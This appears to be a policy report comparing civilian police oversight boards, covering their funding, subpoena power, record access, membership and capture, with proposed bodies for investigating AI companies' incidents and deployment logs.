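Cities usually create oversight boards after a crisis. In a survey of 97 oversight bodies, nearly eight in ten said they began after a local crisis over excessive force or racially biased policing. Krishnamurthy cites a count of 25 new boards in the year after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, as many as in the previous four years combined.

A scandal can by itself change how officers and residents behave. Officers may make fewer stops because they expect criticism, and residents may become more willing to complain or less willing to call the police. *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct* (Ba and Rivera, 2019) found that complaints and crime both rose after a scandal in Chicago. If the city had created an oversight board in the month of the scandal, a before-and-after comparison would have made the board look harmful. Another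 city might happen to create its board just after its worst year, and the same comparison would make the board look effective even though misconduct would have fallen anyway.

The best way around this is to compare officers within one city. *Strengthening police oversight* (Jordan and Kim, 2025) does this in Chicago, where complaints went to supervising investigators more or less at random. Some supervisors were more likely than others to obtain the sworn statements needed to open a full investigation. Officers received fewer new complaints in the first three months if the complaints against them had gone to those supervisors. Before a major scandal, these officers also made more arrests, so they were not simply avoiding the public. After the scandal, the effect on arrests reversed. Jordan and Kim conclude that oversight can improve police behaviour in ordinary times but may backfire when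 scrutiny is already intense.

This is some of the strongest evidence that civilian investigation changes anything, but it concerns what happens when someone opens a case, so we can infer little from it about whether creating a board is enough.

Publishing complaint records may itself change how police behave. Ba, Rim and Rivera (2024), in *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests*, studied two events that made these records public. Afterwards, officers made fewer arrests that ended without a conviction, but the drop was larger among officers with little recorded misconduct than among those with a lot. If AI companies react similarly, publishing incident records might mostly influence the ones that were already careful.

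Cities also hope that boards will increase public trust in the police, but the evidence is rather discouraging. *Does Civilian Oversight Impact Police Legitimacy* reports an experiment in which 2,503 survey respondents read about misconduct cases where a review board agreed or disagreed with the police chief. The board's involvement did not generally make the police seem more legitimate, and disagreement may even have reduced trust in both. I would not judge an AI oversight body by whether it reassures the public, since a body that finds real problems will probably reassure people less.

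Boards with more power may at least hear about more incidents. In an experiment with 1,537 Chicago residents, Krishnamurthy described different proposed boards to different people. Those who read about an elected board that could discipline officers were roughly 5 to 10 percentage points more likely to say they would report misconduct or attend meetings. People do not always do what they say in a survey, but the result is plausible because filing a complaint takes time, and people may not bother if they expect nothing to happen.

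### Staff, caseloads and delay

Even a board with strong formal powers needs staff to use them. Fairley, who used to run Chicago's agency, collected data from sixteen city agencies that investigate the police. She wrote partly to support better funding, but her figures also show weaknesses in the agencies.

| Measure | Typical agency | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget as a share of the police budget | 0.58% on average | 0.15%, Long Beach | 1.37%, San Francisco |
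| Police employees per oversight employee | 215 on average | 65, San Francisco | 483, Long Beach |
| Investigations closed for each one opened | Below 1 at six of ten agencies | 0.77, Albuquerque | 1.26, Washington |
| Investigations closed per budgeted post each year | 16.5 (median) | About 6, Atlanta | About 24, Albuquerque |

Albuquerque's investigators closed the most cases per post but fell furthest behind, while Atlanta's closed the fewest and kept up. Atlanta received only 144 complaints in an average year, and its board can choose which incidents to examine. An agency's workload, and whether it can decline some cases, may therefore matter as much as how fast its staff work.

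Long Beach had the smallest budget relative to its police force but closed more cases than it opened. It closed so many per employee that Fairley excluded it from the productivity comparison as an outlier. She could not consistently separate full investigations from cases that agencies closed early, so a high closure rate may partly reflect how readily an agency drops cases.

When Chicago replaced its police oversight agency in 2016, it guaranteed the new one by law at least 1% of the police department's budget. But the guarantee covered only part of that budget, and the agency received about 0.75% of the total. Fairley found that city officials tend to treat such minimums as maximums. On average, more than a fifth of the agency's posts were vacant, and filling one could take a year. Its pending cases rose from 1,017 in 2017 to 1,835 in 2020.

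After staffing, the agencies' most common explanation for delay was late access to police records and video. Only a handful had standing access, meaning the right to consult records directly without a new request each time. The others had to ask, sometimes repeatedly, or use a subpoena. Some agencies also had a legal deadline for finishing an investigation that wasn't extended while they waited, so a police department could leave them less time to investigate by replying slowly.

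An AI company could do the same, so any deadline for an AI oversight body should pause while a company owes the body records. The body would also need to hire much faster than Chicago does, because after a year the company might have replaced the model under investigation.

A percentage of the overseen organisation's budget would be a poor basis for funding this work. If a developer spent $10 billion on AI over three years, Fairley's average of 0.58% would give its overseers about $19 million a year, which seems a large sum beside most city boards' budgets. Much of the developer's spending goes on chips and data centres, so the overseers' budget would rise when the company built another data centre and fall when computing became cheaper, even if the number of incidents stayed the same. It would make more sense to base the budget on the expected number of serious incidents and the cost of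 investigating each one, including computing, with a reserve for surges such as the one in 2020, when Seattle's agency received more than 19,000 complaints about the policing of protests.

### Where the comparison holds

In both policing and AI, the organisation under scrutiny has most of the evidence, and outsiders may not know what to request. Fairley's findings on delay suggest that a right to request records is much weaker than a right to search for them directly, even if the police eventually hand everything over.

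The organisation under scrutiny also has most of the expertise. Critics of civilian investigators have long argued that outsiders can't understand the police well enough to investigate them. Rosenthal cites the scholars Tim Prenzler and Carol Ronken, who reject this argument because police officers are not the only people who know how to investigate. The critics' argument is stronger for AI, at least for now, since few people outside the leading companies have worked with their newest internal systems. Police oversight agencies already lose trained investigators to better-paid private jobs. An AI oversight body could lose its investigators to the companies it oversees, which would raise concerns about capture as well as staffing.

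Finally, the police department remains after public attention has moved elsewhere. Berkeley's commission had lost staff and political support by the 1990s as activists turned to broader issues. In Nashville, 59% of voters approved a civilian board in 2018, and it later negotiated an agreement on access to police investigative records. In 2023, a new Tennessee law took away the board's power to investigate, and it had about six weeks to adapt. The FRONTIER Act could have a similar effect on state AI laws if Congress passed it without its stronger federal provisions. If an AI oversight body is set up in the months after a scandal, legislators should write its funding and access into law while they are still interested.

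### Where it breaks down

The comparison holds in part because police records, like AI companies' records, are often secret. The Council on Criminal Justice lists sealed internal affairs files and officers' misconduct histories among the records that boards struggle to get. In both fields, overseers may need to read more than they can publish. But a city can order its own police department to open its files, whereas a government generally needs a specific legal power to make a private company do so. Police departments also have few trade secrets and don't compete with one another for customers. Public hearings on the police model would need more exceptions for AI companies, because a rival could use some of what it heard.

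A typical police board oversees one force in one city. Vitoroulis and colleagues advise cities to fit the design of their oversight to local needs, but that advice doesn't transfer well to a handful of AI companies with users around the world. It would be wasteful for fifty local boards to ask OpenAI for the same logs. The provincial and national agencies in Canada and Britain are better models, because one team can cover several forces, compare them, and build up specialist skills.

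Having so few companies would make it harder to learn whether oversight works. Krishnamurthy had about 240 cities to compare, while a researcher studying frontier AI might have five companies, all of which changed their practices after the same scandal. Jordan and Kim's approach is more promising. If an oversight body had too many moderately serious incidents to investigate fully, it could choose some at random for a full investigation and give the others a brief review. Researchers could then compare how often incidents recurred in each group. The most serious cases would always get a full investigation.

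Privacy is a bigger obstacle with AI deployment logs than in most police cases. Body-camera footage shows bystanders and victims, but a complaint normally concerns one encounter, and the complainant wants someone to look at it. AI logs contain the conversations of huge numbers of people who have made no complaint. Access after a particular incident still makes sense, because investigators can start with the transcripts connected to it. Fairley also wants police overseers to have direct access to system-wide data to look for patterns. An AI auditor would need this too, but it would have to search the logs without letting its staff freely read everyone's conversations.

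Some methods of police oversight would not work for AI because there is too much material to review. The typical agency in Fairley's data closed 16.5 investigations a year for each budgeted post. METR and Redwood had 1,300 transcripts for a single incident. One person would need about eight months to read them at an hour each, and many would take far longer than an hour. An AI oversight body could not assign a human investigator to every complaint. It would need automated searches, sampling, a clear threshold for full investigations, and people to check what the automated tools missed.

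AI models also have no equivalent of police unions or officers' employment rights. Police unions have gone to court to block stronger oversight boards in Newark and Albuquerque, and many states have laws that protect officers under investigation. An investigator can re-run a model many times without having to involve a union. Some of the failures of police oversight may therefore be less likely with AI, although companies can still hire lawyers and lobbyists.

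Police officers often have strong protection against investigators, whereas AI company employees who could explain the records may need protection from their employer if they speak to investigators. Ontario took eight years to get rules that made officers cooperate. An AI law could include a duty to cooperate from the start, along with protection for employees who comply.

Discipline also works differently. An officer who knows that an investigator has opened a case may become more careful, as seems to have happened in Chicago. Opening a case on an AI model won't change how it behaves for the next customer unless the company retrains it, restricts its tools or alters its instructions. But one such change can affect millions of users, far more than disciplining a single officer could. The value of an investigation therefore depends heavily on whether the company acts on the findings. American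 cities increasingly require police departments to reply in writing to every recommendation from their overseers, and a law could easily require the same of AI companies.

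## Does an oversight body need the power to compel records?

Companies can act only on what investigators find, and police oversight bodies have often failed to get the records they needed. The civilian board in Newark, New Jersey, lost its subpoena power in court. Los Angeles County voters confirmed subpoena power for their commission in 2020, and New York's board has had it for decades. All three bodies spent years fighting over evidence. Their experience suggests that an oversight body needs the power to compel records, but that this power achieves little without lawyers, deadlines and penalties to enforce it.

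### From demand to contempt

If a scheduling agent wrongly canceled hundreds of appointments at a clinic, a public body with subpoena power in the United States would normally go through four steps to get the transcripts.

1. The body issues the subpoena itself, without asking a judge. It describes the records, such as every transcript from the clinic's account between 3 and 10 March, and sets a date for handing them over.
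2. The company complies, negotiates a narrower demand, or asks for a ruling that cancels the subpoena ("quashes" it).
3. If the company refuses, the body asks a court to enforce the subpoena. Since United States v. Morton Salt (1950), federal courts have mainly asked whether the inquiry is within the body's authority, whether the demand is definite enough and whether the records are relevant. The body does not have to show that anyone broke the law.
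4. If the company disobeys the court's order, the judge can hold it in contempt and impose fines. An individual can go to jail.

The first step may take a few hours, but the third can take years. A company that receives a subpoena must keep the records the subpoena covers while the dispute continues.

### Newark: a board without the power

Newark's council created its Civilian Complaint Review Board in March 2016, after the US Justice Department found a pattern of constitutional violations by the city's police. The police department's internal affairs unit had upheld only one complaint of excessive force in six years. The council gave the board subpoena power and let it investigate complaints at the same time as the police. The police union sued that August.

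A trial judge struck down most of the board's powers, and an appeals court restored many of them, including subpoena power. In the New Jersey Supreme Court's *Fraternal Order of Police, Newark Lodge No. 12 v. City of Newark* (2020), the majority upheld the board but removed its subpoena power. The majority reasoned that a city council can issue subpoenas because it needs evidence to make laws. The council can lend that power to a committee of its own members, but not to this board, which included outsiders. State law let councils give "powers of inquiry" to commissions, but the majority did not read that phrase as including subpoenas, since legislators had used the word "subpoena" elsewhere when they meant it. The chief justice dissented, finding it hard to see how a board could investigate effectively without subpoena power.

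The court also barred the board from investigating a complaint while internal affairs was investigating it. This may have hurt the board as much as losing its subpoena power did, because the police could now keep the board out of a case by opening their own investigation. More than four years after its creation, the board had not investigated a single complaint, according to Police1.

The board's access has since improved. The Newark Police Division's *Civilian Complaint Review Board* (2024), an order to all its officers, gives board staff access to internal affairs files within seven days of a request. Staff must read the files on police premises and can take notes but not make copies. The police must provide copies of less sensitive material, including body-camera video, and a list of what they withhold as confidential, with reasons. But the board can start its own investigation only after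 the police have finished theirs and imposed any discipline. It can then ask the police to reopen the case. If they refuse, it can publish a report, with redactions that the city's public safety director chooses.

State legislators could restore subpoena power, but bills to do so have stalled since 2020, according to Sabino's *New Jersey Cities Are Pressing Resistant State Officials for Civilian Police Oversight* (2025). Mikie Sherrill, then the incoming governor, had told a police union that she supported civilian boards without subpoena power. LegiScan's *NJ S2832* (2026) lists the latest version as pending in a Senate committee since January.

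### Los Angeles County: a power that the sheriff resisted

The Los Angeles commission had a much firmer legal basis. County supervisors gave it subpoena power in January 2020, voters overwhelmingly backed the move in March, and the governor signed a similar state law in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. County sheriff cannot ignore watchdog’s subpoena, judge rules* (2020).

The sheriff, Alex Villanueva, still refused to appear when the commission subpoenaed him to discuss coronavirus in the jails. His lawyer called the subpoena defective and an abuse of power, but Judge Holly Fujie rejected both arguments and found grounds for a contempt hearing, the Long Beach Post reports. By July 2022, the county's lawyers said he had disobeyed six subpoenas in a row, according to Police Magazine's *L.A. County Commissioners Seek Contempt Hearing for Sheriff* (2022).

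In one of its contempt petitions, Los Angeles County (2022) asked a court to act on three subpoenas for Sheriff Villanueva to testify by video in the autumn of 2021. A judge agreed to hold a contempt hearing, but in September 2023 an appeal court told her to reverse that decision. Hey SoCal's *Judge ends LA County’s bid for contempt hearing vs. ex-sheriff* reports that the county still thought it could seek contempt in one step, presumably without first getting a separate court order to testify. Hey SoCal's *LA County loses bid for contempt hearing for Villanueva* (2022) reports that another petition, about alleged gangs of deputies, had already failed for the time being because of omissions in the county's court papers. Villanueva testified in January 2024, more than two years after the first of the 2021 dates. By then he had lost an election and was no longer sheriff.

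The resistance continued under a new sheriff. In February 2025, the commission issued three subpoenas for records of two beatings and a fatal shooting. In one case, a deputy beat Emmett Brock, a 23-year-old teacher, and later pleaded guilty to a federal crime. The commission wants to know why an internal review found no breach of policy, and why a sergeant involved in the incident led an internal investigation. The department had still not complied by July 2026, according to the Los Angeles County Sheriff Civilian Oversight Commission's *California Supreme Court Rejects Appeal of Strong Ruling* (2026).

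The department bases its position on labour law, not on the contents of the files. LAist's *An LA County sheriff oversight panel now has subpoena power* reports that the department, on the advice of the county's lawyers, says the law requires the county to negotiate with the deputies' unions first. The two sides have met seven times in six years. A union official said the negotiations should be fairly simple, and mentioned questions such as whether a deputy should testify in uniform or a suit.

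A dispute in Sonoma County, California, has probably weakened that argument. An oversight office there sued the sheriff in July 2024 over subpoenas he had refused to obey, and won on appeal in March 2026 after first losing. The Los Angeles County Sheriff Civilian Oversight Commission (2026) quoted the ruling in a resolution demanding records for itself. The appeal judges had found no authority for the idea that a county could use a labour agreement to remove a power granted by state law. In July 2026, California's Supreme Court declined to review the decision, and the Sonoma sheriff said he would comply.

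A California law that took effect in January 2026 also entitles civilian overseers to confidential personnel records. The law has led to another round of union negotiations in Los Angeles.

### New York: a power that did not reach the footage

New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB) can issue subpoenas, but for body-camera footage it has relied on requests to the police department. In an internal memo to the board, *BWC and Document Request Issues with the NYPD*, Carayannis (2019) counted 788 unfilled requests in June 2019, up from 23 that February. The average wait for footage had roughly doubled in about half a year, to 42 business days, according to sourced.press. The board normally had only 18 months to complete a case.

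The police sometimes told the board that footage did not exist when it did. In one case they said so three times before somebody leaked the video to a newspaper. In 18 other instances, investigators learned about a recording only because the officer they were interviewing had already watched it. Carayannis noted that the board couldn't count these false replies accurately because it did not know what video the police had. A subpoena would not have solved the problem of false replies, since the board would have needed a reason to doubt a reply before going to court.

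The police also refused some requests outright. They withheld footage in 41 cases because another investigation was under way, and turned down 81 requests because a court had sealed the related arrest. When the board asked for logs of who had been in a station's holding cells, the police blacked out every name except the one the board already knew. They said some of those people's arrests might not be sealed, but that redacting everything was more efficient.

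An agreement in late 2019 let the board's staff search for footage themselves in a secure facility (CCRB, 2020). The backlog shrank, but delays continued. In December 2023, 42 requests, about a quarter of those open, had been pending for at least 90 days, according to a sourced.press article.

The city council then tried to give the board direct access to body-camera footage. Citizens Union's *Bill Memo November 19, 2025* (2025) describes a live connection to the police servers that would let board staff search and save footage remotely. The council passed the bill on 19 December. It covered only unsealed footage, according to the Legal Aid Society's *Legal Aid Lauds City Council for Passage of Bill* (2025). Mayor Eric Adams vetoed it. In Reinvent Albany's *Int. 1451-2025, Granting CCRB Direct Access to NYPD Body-Worn Camera (BWC) Footage* (2026), seventeen organisations protested the council's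 reported decision in January not to override the veto.

| Place | Power to compel | Delay | What the overseers got | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newark | Struck down in 2020 | Over eight years from the board's creation to the access order | Closed files to read on police premises; copies of some records | Bill to restore the subpoena in committee |
| Los Angeles County | Since 2020 | Over two years for the former sheriff's testimony; 17 months and counting for three case files | The testimony, but not the files | Lawsuit filed in June |
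| Sonoma County | Confirmed on appeal in 2026 | Two years from lawsuit to final ruling | A promise to comply | Power settled by the courts |
| New York City | Throughout | 42 business days on average for footage in mid-2019 | Supervised searching from late 2019 | Direct-access bill vetoed |

The Los Angeles commission has subpoena power but has not obtained the files. Newark's board lacks that power, but a written police order now sets a seven-day deadline for its access to records. The deadline applies to a narrower right, though, and the police could presumably change the order.

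### What the boards were missing

The Los Angeles commission had no lawyer who could take its side. The county's lawyers represent both the commission and the sheriff's department, and they had advised the department not to comply. They say they have no conflict of interest because the commission is part of the county government. A grand jury disagreed in June 2026 and recommended that the commission have its own legal staff. The commission eventually bypassed the county's lawyers and found Robert Bonner, a former federal judge who had once chaired it, to file the lawsuit for free.

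A large AI developer can afford to contest every request for records, and it can bear the cost of a long dispute more easily than a small public oversight body can. In a review of police reform in Newark, Johnson (2026) asks New Jersey's legislators to give civilian boards both subpoena power and funding for lawyers. The pending bill would set aside $600,000, which would cover little of the cost if several cities had to litigate for years. An AI law could instead make a company that loses in court pay the oversight body's legal costs whenever the company had no reasonable ground for refusing.

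Clear deadlines would help with less obvious forms of delay. A New York City Council (2024) law gives the police ten business days to provide requested footage to the city's investigation commissioner, or they must explain the delay in writing and estimate when the footage will arrive. AI companies should have to meet the same requirements. They should also have to name who searched for the records and which systems they searched, because it is harder to falsely report that no records were found when someone has to sign the report. The law should say that a company can't refuse a request because it is conducting its own inquiry. Otherwise, companies could copy the tactics of the police in Newark and New York.

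Penalties have to matter to the organisation that pays them. Pasadena Now reports that Villanueva risked at most a $3,000 fine and 15 days in jail over three subpoenas. The jail term might worry a sheriff, but the fine is too small to deter a large company. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in about $27 million a day, so a penalty of 1% of daily revenue would cost it around $270,000 for each day of delay.

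Direct access removes the need for most requests. In its testimony for the New York bill, CCRB (2025) reported deciding about 81% of complaints with body-camera footage on the merits, compared with 54% of those without. Footage probably explains much of this gap, though complaints that an officer's camera captured may also be easier to resolve in other ways. According to the Carayannis memo, some of New York's prosecutors may already be able to search a database of recordings themselves, so the obstacle to direct access does not seem to have been technical.

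The police union's president, quoted by PBA (2025), objected to outsiders using real-time access to "second-guess your every move". Reinvent Albany and its allies replied that investigators would look only at footage relevant to a complaint.

### Does the threat do most of the work?

Supporters of subpoena power often say that it is mainly valuable as a threat. A record holder that knows a court would order disclosure may as well cooperate, so the oversight body will seldom have to issue a subpoena.

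Sonoma gives this idea some support, because the sheriff agreed to comply once he had run out of appeals. Los Angeles is evidence against it, because the sheriff's department there had access to the same appeal ruling in March 2026 and was still refusing in July. New York's board had subpoena power throughout 2019, while its backlog grew to nearly 800 requests. The threat seems to work when the record holder expects to lose quickly, and none of these cases was quick.

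The number of subpoenas a body issues is therefore a poor measure of its success. A body that issued none last year may have received everything it asked for or may have stopped asking. The public would need to know how many requests the body made, how long each took and how many it abandoned to tell the difference.

The threat might work better on an AI company than on a sheriff. Villanueva was an elected politician who could present his defiance as strength to voters, and SCVNews described him attacking the commission at length on Facebook. A developer preparing to sell shares would not want to explain a contempt case to investors. But it might still prefer a contempt case to releasing a transcript that could cost it billions in court, so an AI oversight body should expect to litigate the most important cases. It would make sense for the body to enforce a subpoena early, in a case with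 strong facts, so that the courts settle what it can demand before a disaster makes the question urgent.

### A ladder for AI records

An AI oversight body could have any of four levels of access, each of which leaves a reluctant company with fewer ways to resist.

| Level | What the body can do | What a reluctant company can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ask for records and publicise a refusal | Refuse everything, or choose which dates and systems to share |
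| Duty to answer | Get the records, or written reasons, by a deadline | Interpret the request narrowly, redact heavily, say that nothing exists |
| Subpoena | Get a court order, with penalties for disobeying it | Litigate for months; stay silent about records the body did not describe |
| Standing access | Search the records itself | Leave things unlogged, delete them on schedule, or keep them in systems outside the connection |

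Suppose the oversight body in the clinic example begins by requesting records. The company might provide transcripts for the day of the cancellations but leave out the previous week, when the agent first misread the clinic's calendar. The company would then have chosen the dates, as OpenAI did with METR.

If the company had a duty to answer, it would have to explain the missing week. It might truthfully say that it has "no further incident records" if it never opened an incident file, even though the transcripts exist. A subpoena that named the transcripts would require the company to hand them over. But if the fault began in a separate tool that the agent used to read calendars, investigators who had never heard of the tool would not know to ask for its logs.

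Standing access would let the oversight body continue its investigation in the tool's logs, but only if the developer held them. If the clinic or another supplier held them, the body would need a subpoena that also covered that organisation.

At every level, the body would also need the power to stop records from being deleted, because few AI transcripts would survive a delay like the seventeen months in Los Angeles.

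An oversight body could have standing access to an index of incident files, safety alerts, the tools connected to each agent and the types of log that exist, without the contents of any conversation. It could then subpoena particular transcripts. Continuous access to everyone's conversations would be excessive for most of this work. The index would solve much of the problem that New York's investigators had, because investigators would at least know which records existed.

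### The right to object first

Private companies, unlike police departments, have constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. In Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court considered a city ordinance that required hotels to keep guest records and show them to any police officer on demand. A hotel owner who refused could go to jail for up to six months. The court voted five to four to strike down the inspection rule because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it.

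The decision leaves room for a law that compels disclosure. The majority suggested that the police could use an administrative subpoena, which a hotel owner could challenge before handing anything over. If officers suspected that the owner would tamper with the register in the meantime, they could guard it until the hearing. An AI law could similarly freeze deletion immediately, allow a short period for objections, and then require disclosure.

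Patel makes unrestricted standing access harder to defend. The court allows some inspections without prior review in "closely regulated" industries, but has recognised only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, and AI developers could argue that they are less closely regulated than hotels. A law could reduce the legal risk by letting the company challenge the terms before access begins, and again whenever the body asks for a new type of record. Access to an index would also be easier to justify than access to the conversations. Those conversations belong partly to users, who have their own rights, and an ordinary subpoena may not be enough to obtain the conversations from a company covered by the federal law on stored communications.

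### Secrets, lawyers and silence

Companies will object that their records contain trade secrets. American courts usually respond by limiting who may see the evidence. Publication is riskier for the government. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that if the government promises to keep a company's trade secrets confidential and then discloses them, it may owe the company compensation. For the most sensitive technical files, an AI oversight body could use Newark's arrangement of reading on the premises and taking notes. But it should be able to order the company to preserve an exact copy in case the two sides later disagree about what a file contained.

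Lawyer-client privilege is harder to overcome because it can block disclosure completely. It covers confidential communications made to get legal advice but not the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in Upjohn Co. v. United States (1981). A transcript that an AI agent generated while rescheduling patients does not become privileged when the company sends it to a lawyer. The company's analysis of what went wrong might be privileged if lawyers commissioned it to prepare for a lawsuit.

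Legal privilege gives companies a reason to run every incident investigation through their lawyers, though this doesn't always keep the findings private. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court in 2020 ordered the bank to hand over a security firm's report, even though the bank's lawyers had supervised the work, because the bank would have needed a similar report anyway. An AI law could require companies to write a factual record of every serious incident, whether or not lawyers were involved. It could also require them to list any other document they claimed was privileged and give the reason, and let a judge read the document privately if the oversight body disputed the claim.

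Self-incrimination is a weaker objection for companies. The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give evidence against themselves, but the Supreme Court has held for more than a century that corporations do not have this right. An engineer could still refuse to answer questions that might expose them to prosecution. A law could let the oversight body compel the answers if it barred prosecutors from using them against the engineer, but such immunity can ruin a later criminal case. Newark's order forbids its board to grant immunity, and an AI oversight body should probably need a prosecutor's consent to grant it.

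The last objection is that companies will write less down if outsiders can demand what they write. This is plausible but hard to measure, because nobody can count the memos that employees decided not to write. It applies much less to deployment logs than to staff discussions. Software creates the logs automatically, and a company that turned them off would make it harder for its own engineers to fix faults. But an employee who suspects that an agent is unsafe may well call a colleague instead of sending a message.

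Lawsuits and regulators such as the FTC already give American companies a reason to write less down, so one more body with subpoena power may change their record-keeping only slightly. The body could question employees under oath about what they discussed, and the law could penalise a company for failing to keep a required log even if nobody can prove what it would have contained. Some industries protect candid accounts through confidential reporting schemes, and a similar scheme might recover some of what employees stopped writing down.

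## Who should sit on the body, and how can it resist capture?

Los Angeles County's sheriff fought his overseers openly, but an oversight body can also fail quietly if its members never ask for the records. Some of the earliest American attempts at civilian control failed this way. Vitoroulis and colleagues describe volunteer commissions that mayors and councils appointed in the Progressive Era to direct the police, often with the power to hire and fire the chief. The commissions achieved little because their members were politically entrenched and frequently deferred to the chief.

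### Who chooses the members?

New York and Oakland both divide the choice among several officials. Florida has given it to the police.

| Board | Who chooses the members | People with police experience |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, 15 members | Mayor 5, council 5, public advocate 1; the police commissioner nominates 3; the mayor and the council's speaker choose the chair together | Only the commissioner's nominees |
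| Oakland, 7 regular members | Mayor 3, selection panel of residents 4 | No serving officers, former Oakland officers or police union representatives |
| Florida since 2024, 3 to 7 members | The sheriff or police chief chooses everyone | At least one retired officer |

In New York, panels of three members decide most complaints, and the city charter forbids a panel made up of only the mayor's, only the council's or only the police commissioner's members. A police nominee can explain why an officer might have acted as they did, but cannot clear the officer without other members' votes. The board is most vulnerable to the mayor, who also appoints and can dismiss the police commissioner. Including the commissioner's nominees and the jointly chosen chair, the mayor can influence nine of the fifteen seats. In 2024, Mayor Adams's administration asked the board's interim chair, Arva Rice, to step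 down after she publicly criticised how the police handled a fatal shooting case. The administration may have had other reasons, but the request will presumably make later chairs more reluctant to criticise the police.

Oakland's voters created their commission in 2016 with a selection process that makes this harder. Each of the eight councillors names one resident to the selection panel and the mayor names one, so no politician controls it. The commission has been willing to act, and in 2020 it joined the mayor in dismissing the police chief, Anne Kirkpatrick. She sued, saying that the city had retaliated against her for reporting misconduct by commissioners, and a jury awarded her more than $337,000. Independent members can misuse their power too, so somebody must be able to remove them for serious misconduct.

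An AI oversight body could borrow Oakland's idea of putting a selection panel between the politicians and the members. Reserving seats for company nominees, as New York does for its police, would work less well. Nominees could explain how logs and tools work in practice, but one from OpenAI would be reading the incident files of Anthropic, a competitor. New York doesn't have this problem because it has only one police department. It would be safer for each company to send non-voting staff to answer questions about its own cases.

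### Should former insiders investigate?

Board members usually set policy and decide cases, while paid staff do most of the investigating. The main dispute about staff is whether to hire people who used to work for the organisation under scrutiny. Former employees know which records exist and which explanations are implausible, but they may still feel loyal to old colleagues.

Rosenthal found that every agency in his study of critical incident investigators hires retired police officers. Only British Columbia's law sets a goal of doing without them, which the province had not met when he wrote. Israel announced in 2005 that a similar unit would switch to civilian staff, but the unit was still preparing to do so fourteen years later.

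Ontario's Special Investigations Unit bars serving officers but hires retired ones. In 2008 the provincial ombudsman, André Marin, criticised the unit's pro-police culture, giving as one example its tolerance of staff displaying police insignia. A 2017 review by the judge Michael Tulloch recommended that at least half of the investigators on each team, excluding forensic specialists, should have no police background. He did not propose removing former officers altogether, and he described how hard it was to hire civilians for the work.

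Some other Canadian agencies, including those in Alberta and Nova Scotia, borrow serving officers, which is called secondment. Rosenthal points out that the only public evidence of actual capture in Canada concerns Ontario and British Columbia, which both forbid secondment, even though secondment seems riskier because the officers will eventually return to their own forces. A director can send a biased seconded officer back to their force much more easily than they can remove a permanent investigator in Ontario or British Columbia, who has civil service protection.

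Rosenthal suggests comparing how often the two kinds of agency file charges. His figures cover one year for each agency and don't settle whether borrowed officers are more lenient. Ontario filed about 9 charges per 100 investigations, and Alberta, which borrows officers, filed about 6. Nova Scotia also borrows officers but filed about 18 per 100, based on only 28 investigations. The incidents may also have differed in seriousness.

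AI companies make much the same argument as police chiefs. In Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026), companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that employees of the leading labs are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point, since someone who has debugged a company's agent logs will notice a missing tool record sooner than an accountant would.

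British Columbia originally barred anyone who had been a police officer there in the previous five years from working as an investigator at its police oversight office, but in 2019 legislators let the office's director make exceptions. Five years would be far too long in AI, because anyone who left a company that long ago left before ChatGPT existed. An oversight body could hire recent employees but keep them off cases about their former employer for, say, two years. During that time they could still teach colleagues how such systems work. Ontario's experience suggests that the body should also limit the proportion of former insiders on each team, because the problem there was the whole unit's culture as much as any one person's loyalty.

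### A test of capture in Queensland

According to Rosenthal, the Australian criminologist Tim Prenzler was the first academic to apply capture theory to police oversight. The theory attributes weak regulation to industries wearing down their regulators' impartiality and zeal. In *Civilian oversight of police*, Prenzler (2000) tested it on Queensland's Criminal Justice Commission by analysing reports on significant issues involving the commission and the police.

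Prenzler found that the commission was sometimes zealous in enforcement but generally weak. It relied on seconded police investigators. It also helped to manage the police and ran joint operations with them against organised crime, so it depended on the cooperation of the force it was supposed to investigate. Audits showed that police involvement in investigations and discipline contributed to a marked attrition of complaints. Even so, the evidence did not confirm direct capture. Prenzler thought that a strategy of appeasement, an overly legalistic culture and poor quality control might also explain the weakness.

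An AI evaluator that writes a mild report may be captured, but it could also be timid, short of staff or simply right. The removal of findings is easier to observe. An AI oversight body could record every problem its investigators raised in a draft, whether it stayed in the final report, and who asked for its removal. If problems regularly disappeared after the company commented, even though the evidence hadn't changed, that would be a much better sign of capture than the report's tone.

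Prenzler's remedies included a clearer separation between the police and their regulator, and he later went further. *Queensland's New Crime and Corruption Commission* (Prenzler, 2022) argues that a model commission should use trained civilian specialists to investigate all complaints itself, or at least all the intermediate and serious ones. Prenzler's *Models of Police Oversight and Complaints Handling Processes* reaches a similar conclusion, based partly on testimony from a former police ombudsman for Northern Ireland. The case for separation is strong, but Ontario's unit developed a police culture even though it was separate and did its own investigations.

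### How overseers become dependent

**Access.** Queensland's commission needed the police as partners, and METR needs AI companies to invite it back. METR admitted that concern about future invitations had affected its drafting of the Hugging Face report, explaining that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". Few organisations would have disclosed such an influence, but it is the mechanism that Prenzler was looking for. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority that METR has over it.

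**Expertise.** Rosenthal reports Prenzler's view that underfunding makes capture more likely because it forces an overseer to rely on the police for support. Jamaica's agency for investigating police shootings needed a legal amendment to clarify that it could do its own forensic examinations, but legislators had not passed one when Rosenthal wrote. Without clear authority, such an agency may have to rely on the police for ballistics in cases against officers. METR had a milder version of this problem at OpenAI, where it needed free computing credits from the company and help from OpenAI staff to understand the data.

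**Money.** Governments have often defunded police oversight bodies after police opposed them. The Australian state of Victoria abolished its Police Complaints Authority in 1988, about two years after it began work. The AI evaluator METR does not take funding from frontier AI companies, but its critics ask where the evaluators' donors get their money. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators. He asks how people would react if the investments were in BP and Shell instead.

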